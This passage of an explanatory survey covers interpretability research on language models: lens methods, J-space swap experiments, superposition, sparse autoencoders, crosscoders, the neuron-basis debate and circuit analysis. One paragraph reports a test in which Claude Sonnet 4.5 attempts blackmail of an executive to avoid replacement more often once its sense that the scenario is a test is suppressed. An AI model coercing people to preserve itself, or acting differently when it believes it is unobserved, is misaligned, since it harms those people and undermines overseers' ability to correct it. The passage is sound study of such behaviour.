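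Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found a more complicated shape in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a text has line breaks at a fixed width, predicting the next break depends on how many characters the current line already has. Averaging the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150 produced a winding curve with about 95% of its variance in six dimensions. A straight line would use one dimension, but 41 and 42 would be hard to tell apart on a scale that runs to 150. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would separate them, but it would take 150 dimensions, and 41 would be no closer to 42 than to 90. The curve uses few dimensions and keeps nearby counts close together but distinguishable. Certain attention heads rotate it to line up with a similar curve for the line width, which lets them detect when the count is getting close to the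 limit.

These shapes refute the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every concept has one direction and one strength. Treating the circle as two ordinary concepts, one for each coordinate, doesn't solve the problem, because the coordinates are not independent (their squares always add up to 1). But the circle still lies in a plane, so a weaker version remains possible, in which the activation is the sum of a part in that plane and a part outside it. Engels and colleagues later changed their paper's title to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, which is compatible with this weaker version. The weaker version is also harder to test, since almost any shape fits into a large enough subspace. It is meaningful only if the subspaces are small and changing what is in one of them alters the related behaviour and little else.

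### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

Linear probes need labelled examples, but the vocabulary provides a ready-made set of directions, because every token already has an unembedding vector. The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to an activation $h_\ell$ from an earlier layer $\ell$, as if the model stopped there:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

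Here norm is the usual rescaling before the unembedding. The toy model in the first section has no rescaling. At "cabinet", the logit lens gives "are" a probability of 0.42 before the layer and 0.79 after it.

This works only if the earlier layer uses the same coordinates as the last one. Suppose a middle layer represents "spider" as (1, 0), later layers turn this into (0, 1), and (0, 1) is also the unembedding vector for "spider". The logit lens multiplies (1, 0) by (0, 1) and gets a score of 0. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, proposed a correction, the Jacobian lens or J-lens:

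$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \text{J-lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The derivative is a matrix that gives the effect of a small change at position $t$ on the final residual vector at position $t'$. The average covers 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, every position $t$, and every $t'$ from $t$ onwards. Averaging is meant to remove effects that occur only in one context. In the example, $J_\ell$ takes (1, 0) to (0, 1), so "spider" scores 1. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the J-lens vector for one token, the direction that on average most raises that token's score now or later in the text.

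The tuned lens also fits a linear map for each layer, but trains it to match the model's final prediction. On a prompt whose answer, "red", depends on first identifying Mars, the tuned lens shows "red" from 38% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the J-lens shows "Mars" first. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explains the difference in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026): a trained map picks up anything that correlates with the final answer, while the derivative that the J-lens uses measures the effect of a push too small to set off further computation. The J-lens recovered known intermediate steps better than both other lenses on all six sets of prompts that Gurnee and colleagues tried, but it was the worst of the three at predicting the next token.

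### Experiments on the J-space

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so weighted sums of J-lens vectors could produce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations that a small number of J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, can produce with non-negative weights. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space component of the activations never accounts for more than 10% of their variance.

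To test whether the model uses it, they exchange one concept for another. If $V$ has the two J-lens vectors as its columns and $V^{+}$ is its pseudoinverse, the exchange is

$$c=V^{+}h,\qquad h'=h+V(\tilde c-c)$$

where $\tilde c$ is $c$ with its two entries swapped. Everything outside the plane of the two vectors stays the same. When they asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, swapping Soccer for Rugby changed the answer to "Rugby". This is not very surprising, because the lens selects directions by their effect on output. The better evidence comes from steps that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping spider for ant changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and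 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The spider vector does not seem to work only because it overlaps with the vector for "8". If it did, swapping the animals and swapping the answers directly should take effect at the same depth, but the animal swap took effect about 17 percent earlier.

These swaps don't show that the J-space is special, since other directions for the same concept might work equally well. So Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors from averaged activations, without using the lens, and split each vector into a J-space part and a remainder.

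| What the researchers swapped | New item among top five predictions | New answer to a two-step question comes first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part held only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance in the naming test and roughly 10–15% in the question test. Most of each vector thus distinguishes one concept from another but has little effect on the answer, like the unused coordinate in the steering example. However, the naming test scaled every part to the same length, which made the J-space part nearly four times as large, relative to the remainder, as it normally is. The 59% therefore shows that these directions are effective, but not how much they contribute at their usual size.

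Many different computations can use the same J-lens vector. Replacing the vector for France with the one for China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 such relations, 76 of 192 swaps put the right new answer first, and doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Country names worked best and number words worst. This may be because the model handles small numbers elsewhere, or because its representation of a number doesn't match the vector for any single token.

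Some tasks do not depend on the J-space even when they need the same information. When the model was given a Spanish passage, swapping Spanish for French in the J-space made it name French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The difference was even clearer with character counts. The model gave the length of a line as 46, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed its answer to 65. No numbers appeared in the lens when it only had to continue the text, and the swap did not move the line break. Presumably the model tracks line length in that case with a curve like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

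Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position across a band of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to output. When they used the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero, while performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification barely changed. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps. They call the affected tasks flexible and the others automatic, but they also suggest defining automatic tasks as those that don't depend on the J-space, which makes the distinction partly circular. They acknowledge that they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space.

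Removing a few chosen concepts can also make harmful behaviour more likely. In a test where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". Removing the directions for concepts like these reduced how often the model called the scenario a test from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. In most runs, the model still declined on ethical grounds.

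### The comparison with a global workspace

The title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain has many specialised processors working unconsciously and in parallel, and that information becomes conscious when a shared workspace makes it available to them all. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space has several of this workspace's functions: the model can report its contents, reason with them and use them in many different tasks. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experience. They also do not claim to have found separate specialised processors or the recurrent loops that sustain activity in the brain. A transformer has no such loops within a single forward pass.

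Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory's neuronal version, reviewed the work with colleagues at Anthropic's invitation. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they call it a landmark but list several differences. The J-space seemed too large to them, because it had about 25 active vectors while human working memory holds three or four items. Part of that gap comes from counting related words separately. When Sonnet 4.5 read lists of unrelated words, only about six appeared in the lens at a time across all the layers, and one or two in any single layer.

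Dehaene and colleagues also asked for evidence of ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of a stimulus into awareness. Anthropic's researchers later added an experiment in which they blended the embeddings of two countries in varying proportions. In early layers the activation changed smoothly with the proportions, but from about 38% of the model's depth it switched sharply from one country to the other. That fits ignition, although a network without a workspace could also make a sharp choice between two inputs.

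### Tests on open models

All of these numbers come from Anthropic's closed models. Nanda reports that the core claims replicated on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. He is convinced that models keep intermediate results in some kind of working memory, but has no strong opinion on the comparison with the brain. On some Qwen prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate step, so the evidence that the step comes first was less clear. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives, and would use it mainly to suggest hypotheses. Neuronpedia's public demonstration, *Jacobian lens*, shows "spiders" for the same question on a Qwen model and also covers Gemma, Llama and GPT-OSS models.

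*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post by a self-described beginner who used AI to write the code, mainly measured how well each lens recovers the next token. The logit lens beat the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The J-lens also came last on next-token recovery in Anthropic's comparison. In the post, it did worse on the following five tokens too, which is harder to explain because its definition includes later output. But the post did not test hidden intermediate steps or swaps, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2. The larger of the two models has only 355 million parameters, so the result may not apply to models that can answer two-step questions.

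*J-space, open models*, a set of experiments by Elie, is also informal, and an AI agent did most of the work and writing. The experiments found early, middle and late blocks of layers in Qwen3-1.7B, similar to those in Sonnet 4.5. They also measured how long a small change to an activation keeps affecting later output. At one middle layer, in 4,096-token texts, the effect 96 tokens later was 26% of the effect 12 tokens later, and it kept shrinking with distance. The effect hardly faded over the same range in 128-token texts, but this was largely an artefact of the short texts. If this holds up, the middle layers don't keep a concept active over long stretches of text. This may be unnecessary, because attention can retrieve the concept from the position where the model first computed it.

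## Neurons, superposition and sparse dictionaries

The J-lens works on directions in the residual stream, whose individual coordinates need not mean anything. The neurons inside an MLP layer are a more natural place to look for individual meanings, because the layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, and rotating the neuron activations would change what the layer computes. Early interpretability researchers hoped that each neuron would respond to one recognisable property. Some neurons do, but many respond to several seemingly unrelated properties. *Towards monosemanticity*, a 2023 report by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It also mentions a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

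Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. We can't tell from a high activation which of the neuron's properties is present, and ablating the neuron affects all of them.

### The superposition argument

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. This became the leading explanation.

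The argument rests on two assumptions. The first is the linear representation hypothesis, that each feature is a direction. The second is that a model has more useful features than neurons. Recognising tens of thousands of surnames, towns and programming functions helps a model predict web text well, but a layer may have only a few thousand neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that, by the pigeonhole principle, the features can't then each have their own neuron. But a shortage of neurons doesn't by itself make features share them, because the model could give each of the most useful features its own neuron and ignore the rest.

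Features can usefully share neurons only if they are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Few texts contain both Korean verbs and HTTP requests, so a neuron that serves both rarely has to represent them together. The network also needs room for the extra directions. Only $d$ directions can be exactly perpendicular in $d$ dimensions, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with $d$, as the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma implies. *What are polysemantic neurons* cautions that networks may never get near this limit, because the estimate covers storing features but not computing with them. Nearly perpendicular directions still interfere slightly, so the network also needs a nonlinearity to remove small errors.

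### Five features on a plane

Suppose a model has to store five features in two dimensions. It can give each feature a direction of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart like the points of a pentagon, and read each feature by taking the dot product of the activation with its direction. When only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, its reading is 1. The other four readings should be 0, but they are cos 72° = 0.31 for the two neighbouring features and cos 144° = −0.81 for the other two. Adding a bias of −0.31 to every reading and then applying a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes these false readings.

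| Active features | Readings of features 1 to 5 | After the bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |
| All five | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The bias also lowers the correct reading to 0.69. Making every direction about 1.2 times as long and setting the bias to −0.45 brings the reading back to 1, but a feature present at strength 0.3 would still be read as 0.

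The scheme fails when too many features are active together. If only features 1 and 3 are active, there is a reading for feature 2 but none for 1 or 3. If all five are active, their directions cancel and the activation is the same as if none were. These failures matter less when features are rarely active together. If each feature is independently active 5% of the time, two or more are active on about 2% of inputs, compared with 81% if each is active half the time.

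Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on this problem to see whether gradient descent would find such a solution. The network compresses a list of feature strengths $x$ into fewer dimensions and tries to recover it:

$$\hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b)$$

Each column of $W$ is one feature's direction, and the loss weights errors on some features more heavily than errors on others. When all five features were always present, the network, which had two dimensions, stored the two most important features along perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. If one feature in a pair has value 1 and the other is absent, the absent feature's output is −1 before the ReLU, which sets it to zero. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions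 arranged as a pentagon.

A real layer has many more dimensions, which reduces interference. In 4,096 dimensions, the dot product of two random directions of length 1 is typically about 0.016. With 40 other features active, the interference on any one reading is around $\sqrt{40/4096}$ = 0.1, which a modest threshold would remove. With 1,000 active, it is around 0.5, and no threshold would reliably separate it from a real feature.

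So training can produce superposition when features are sparse and outnumber the available dimensions. Whether language models meet these conditions is an open empirical question, because nobody has an independent list of their features. The toy networks only store features and read them back, whereas a language model also has to compute new features from them.

### Other causes of polysemantic neurons

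Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they may seem. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, "plural" along (1, 1) and "question" along (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, researchers often conflate the two ideas. The distinction matters in practice because rotating the layer's coordinates would give each of these two features its own coordinate, but no rotation could do that for five features in two dimensions.

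The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes networks that develop polysemantic units even when they have spare capacity. Redundancy caused by noise in training is another possible explanation for polysemantic units. According to the review, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) looked for both dedicated and polysemantic neurons in language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, using linear probes each limited to a few neurons. Some properties, such as whether a text is in French, seemed to have a dedicated neuron in the middle layers. In early layers, the models seemed to recognise many common word pairs through combinations of polysemantic neurons.

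### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer does use superposition, its features are directions that don't line up with the neurons, and researchers have to find them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation $h$ from a few entries of a long list. Its dictionary holds $m$ directions $d_i$, usually many more than $h$ has dimensions:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(h-b_d)+b_e\big),\qquad \hat h=b_d+\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\,d_i$$

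$$\mathcal L=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The encoder, $W_e$ and $b_e$, computes how strongly each dictionary feature is active, and the decoder adds up the corresponding directions. The loss penalizes reconstruction error and every active feature, with λ setting the weight of the feature penalty. This penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because otherwise halving every $f_i$ and doubling every $d_i$ would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

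This penalty also makes the SAE underestimate how strong features are. If a feature's true strength is 1 along a direction of length 1, the loss $(1-f)^2+\lambda f$ is lowest when the SAE's estimate is $f=1-\lambda/2$, which is 0.9 for λ = 0.2. Gao, la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest entries for each activation.

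An SAE also can't recover information that superposition has destroyed. In the pentagon, features 1 and 3 at full strength give the same vector as feature 2 at strength 0.62. When features 1 and 3 are the active ones, the correct description has a penalty of 2λ and the wrong one 0.62λ, so minimizing the loss selects feature 2. The SAE's output is correct only if the model's features are as sparse as the loss assumes.

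Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. In their main dictionary of 4,096 features, some responded to Arabic script and others to DNA sequences. A human rater scored how well he could explain samples of neurons and features without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which meant he couldn't form a hypothesis, and the median feature scored 12.

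### Crosscoders

Two separately trained SAEs have unrelated dictionaries, so feature 700 in one need not correspond to feature 700 in the other. This is awkward for anyone who wants to compare a model before and after fine-tuning, or at two checkpoints. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced crosscoders to solve this in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). A crosscoder reads the activations $h^{(s)}$ for the same token from several sources $s$, which can be layers, models or checkpoints. It computes one shared list of strengths and rebuilds each source with that source's own decoder:

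$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_s W_e^{(s)}h^{(s)}+b_e\Big),\qquad \hat h^{(s)}=b_d^{(s)}+\sum_i f_i\,d_i^{(s)}$$

$$\mathcal L=\sum_s\lVert h^{(s)}-\hat h^{(s)}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\sum_s\lVert d_i^{(s)}\rVert$$

Each feature therefore has one strength per token but a separate direction in every source. The decoder norm $\lVert d_i^{(s)}\rVert$ is the length of the feature's vector in source $s$, and it measures how much the feature contributes to rebuilding that source per unit of strength. If a feature has norms of 1 and 0 in two checkpoints, the crosscoder uses it to rebuild only the first. Norms of 0.9 and 1 suggest that both checkpoints represent it. To track features through training, researchers follow these norms from one checkpoint to the next.

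A norm of zero doesn't prove that the feature is absent. Suppose a concept's vector has length 0.1 in a base model and 1 in the fine-tuned version. With the strength fixed at 1 and λ = 0.2, the best decoder norm for the base model minimises $(0.1-n)^2+0.2n$, which gives exactly 0. The concept looks like a product of fine-tuning even though the base model already represented it weakly. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found this error among the supposedly new features of a fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025). They largely avoided it by replacing the penalty with a rule that keeps the largest entries, though even an accurate norm doesn't show that the model uses the feature.

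### What SAEs found in large models

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied SAEs with up to 34 million features to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although they had trained the SAE only on text. When they fixed this feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Other features responded to errors in computer code or to flattery. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations.

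Both dictionaries were incomplete. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, using fewer than 300 features per token on average. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Roughly 65% of that dictionary's features never became active. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, its loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power, so what an SAE leaves out may include information the model uses.

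### The case against SAEs

The features an SAE finds may depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. On one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per dictionary, only about 30% of the features were shared across seeds. The dictionaries may each be correct but incomplete. If the model represents Monday, weekdays and dates in general, one run may find a feature for Monday and another may find one for weekdays. That would make individual features easier to trust, but no single dictionary would list everything the model represents. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE as a useful decomposition rather than a full inventory.

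In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. An automated system for explaining features gave these SAEs scores similar to those for trained models. This can happen because a random network still receives real text, and its activations at "cabinet" differ from those at "senator", so a dictionary can contain an easily explained feature for each word. A high average explanation score is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned, though the features of trained models may still be meaningful. SAE studies need a random network as a control.

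Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAE features make better inputs for probes. They used more than 100 classification datasets and focused on conditions that should favour a good dictionary, such as scarce data, wrong labels and test data unlike the training data. Probes on SAE features did better on some datasets but had no consistent advantage over ordinary probes on the activations. Unlike probes, SAEs need no labels, so they can still be a source of hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by other means.

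The curved representations in the last section are a problem for the method's basic assumption. An SAE has to cover a circle of weekdays or a curve of character counts with many separate directions, each active on a short stretch. Someone who examines these directions one at a time would miss that they form a single shape. But Engels and colleagues found the circle in GPT-2 by grouping similar SAE directions and plotting the activations that each group reconstructed, so researchers can still recover the shape from the separate directions.

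By 2025 many researchers had lost confidence in SAEs as a general solution. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a 2026 overview for a general audience, describes features that turned out to be less specific than their labels suggested, such as one labeled "God" that might be active on any awe-inspiring text.

### Cammarata's case for neurons

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026 by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. He co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous, and he now says that he and his colleagues misread that neuron.

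The neuron belongs to InceptionV1, an image model that Google built in 2014. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes, which appear in both a cat's pointed face and a car's front seen at an angle. People can find a common theme in any set of pictures after the fact, so the theory needs to predict something new. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision of 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

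Cammarata's test of superposition is stronger evidence than this one neuron. If networks pack unrelated features together when they run short of neurons, smaller versions of a network should have more arbitrary mixtures. He trained versions of InceptionV1 with an improved architecture across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones instead had broader neurons, such as one for cars of all kinds, which split into neurons for particular cars as the network grew. With the size and training data unchanged, the new architecture also made 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. This is good evidence about InceptionV1, but that model only had to sort images into 1,000 categories. A language model may have far fewer neurons relative to the number of features it could usefully represent.

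For language models, his main idea is recursive generalisation, in which a neuron first detects one thing and then comes to detect related things as well. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The combination might seem arbitrary to someone who saw only the finished neuron. This account differs from superposition because each new meaning is similar to an old one, whereas superposition favours features that rarely occur together, whether or not they are similar.

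In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. The word "pole" matters here. In many current models, including Qwen3, the activation of a neuron is a product of two numbers:

$$a=\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x),\qquad \text{added to the stream: } a\,w$$

where $x$ is the MLP's input, $g$, $u$ and $w$ are the neuron's learned vectors, and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The product can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each sign is a pole. A neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative would therefore count as two poles with one job each.

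### Are the new figures comparable with the old ones?

The rise from 1.7% to 90% that many readers took from the essay compares different models by different standards.

| Source | Model | What was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer | Rater's score for explaining a neuron | Median 0 of 14 |
| OpenAI project, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons with a sufficiently predictive explanation | 1.7% |
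| Cammarata | GPT-2 XL | Neurons with one main meaning | About 70% of 500 |
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | Poles with one main job | About 90% |

The two figures for GPT-2 XL are the closest comparison because the model is the same, but they use different standards. In the 2023 project *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 write an explanation of each neuron and then predict the neuron's activations from it, and scored the match. Having one main meaning is an easier standard to meet, because the explanation doesn't have to predict how strongly the neuron fires on each token. Some of the increase presumably comes from better tools, but that effect can't be separated from the change of standard using the published figures.

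Cammarata says the percentage also depends on how weak an activation one considers and on what counts as one thing. His Titanic neuron, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He warns against treating the figure as precise, and includes it partly because early reviewers felt lost without a number.

In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made measurements that depend less on this kind of judgement. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP neurons. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on every forward pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. The model's predictions therefore depend mostly on strong activations, which gives some justification for ignoring the weak ones that make neurons seem to respond to unrelated inputs.

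They then grouped each neuron's firings by cause and effect instead of by the topic of the text. For each firing, they traced which earlier components drove the neuron and which later ones used its output, and clustered the results into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that was far more important than the rest. AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron, and a judge model used it to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text rarely contains anything like the description. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate strong activations token by token, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

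### Judging neurons by what they add

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, defines a neuron's meaning by its output, whereas most earlier studies looked at the inputs that make it fire. Whatever the input, a neuron can only add a multiple of its fixed vector $w$ to the residual stream, so Shone and Dunlap read $w$ with the Jacobian lens, which lists the tokens that $w$ makes more likely.

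One example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that fires on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about the author of the Gospel of John. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. An existing automated description of the neuron, based on what activates it, doesn't mention the name.

By this standard, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled. This result isn't comparable to Cammarata's figures and doesn't show that 99% of neurons represent a single concept, because it measures outputs and counts sampled cases, not neurons. A neuron can meet the standard while firing for several unrelated reasons, if the same output suits all of them. A neuron that adds one concept when positive and another when negative also meets it, because it never adds both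 at once.

If neurons took part in many unrelated features, as superposition suggests, their output vectors should be mixtures, and the lens should often show words from several topics. It rarely does, but the lens is biased towards concepts that match single tokens, and it might show only the one or two largest contributions of a vector that contributed slightly to a hundred features. Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers, where most outputs kept roughly the same meaning.

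*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as SAE features had failed to beat ordinary probes. But steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Using neurons requires no extra training or second network, which may be their main practical advantage over SAEs.

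### Reactions

Some early responses to Cammarata's essay were ecstatic. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought it might be a major moment in scientific history. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected the reactions in his newsletter thezvi, thinks the work is important but that people have made exaggerated claims about it. He notes that interpretability researchers were much calmer than people outside the field.

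Neel Nanda's reaction was among the calmer ones. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he found the essay interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. He thought it defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. He also doubts that explaining neurons individually can guarantee a complete understanding. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with one for socks.

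testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that the results depend on the prompts that researchers use. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and a description that works on ordinary text might not cover those.

The new evidence may also be compatible with superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, which is what Linsefors (2026) expects in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved, and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. She also cites a result from a Goodfire method for splitting a model's weights into simpler parts, in which the MLP layers had fewer active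 parts than neurons.

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in total, and all of them write to a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. That is 112 neurons for each dimension, so most of their output directions would have to overlap even if every neuron represented only one feature. Researchers who want to read the stream rather than the neurons would still need some way to separate those directions.

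## Circuits: how components combine to produce an answer

Researchers look for circuits to explain how a model gets from a prompt to an answer, since even a good description of every neuron or feature doesn't explain this. A model can be drawn as a graph, with components such as attention heads or neurons as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a subgraph that carries out one identifiable task. To find one, researchers usually pick a narrow task with a single right answer, then look for a small set of components that can still perform it when everything else is disabled.

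### Three tests for a circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed three tests for a circuit. Let $F$ be a score for how well a set of components does the task, $M$ the whole model, $C$ the circuit, and $C\setminus K$ the circuit with the components in $K$ knocked out.

- Faithfulness: $|F(M)-F(C)|$ is small.
- Completeness: $|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$ is small for every $K\subseteq C$.
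- Minimality: for every component $v$ in $C$, some $K\subseteq C\setminus\{v\}$ makes $|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$ large.

Suppose a model has three heads, A, B and D. A and B can each supply the right answer alone, and D does nothing, so the score is 3 if A or B is working and 0 otherwise. The circuit {A} is faithful, because it scores 3 like the whole model. But it isn't complete, because if we knock out A, the circuit scores 0 while the model still scores 3 using B. The circuit {A, B} is complete. It's also minimal, because removing A after B lowers the score from 3 to 0, even though removing A first changes nothing. Adding D would break minimality, since removing D never changes the score.

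### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Wang's team applied these tests to GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". Across 100,000 generated sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56. To solve the task, it is enough to find the names, drop the one that occurs twice and output the other.

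To find the heads responsible, they worked backwards from the output with path patching. This form of activation patching replaces a head's output with its output on a similar sentence with three unrelated names, but only along direct routes to a chosen destination, such as the logits or a later head's query. They froze the other heads along the way to measure only the direct effect. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

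| Class | Heads | Acts at | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | "went" | Copies information about "John" from the position before |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and signals where it is |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | Attends to "went" and gives a similar signal |
| S-inhibition | 4 | "to" | Turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | "to" | Attends to "Mary" and raises its logit |
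| Negative name mover | 2 | "to" | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | "to" | Takes over when the name movers are knocked out |

At the second "John", the duplicate token heads attend directly to the first one. The induction heads attend to "went", because the previous token heads have already marked it as the word after "John". Induction heads normally predict that the same word will follow again, but here later heads use their output as a sign that "John" is a repeat.

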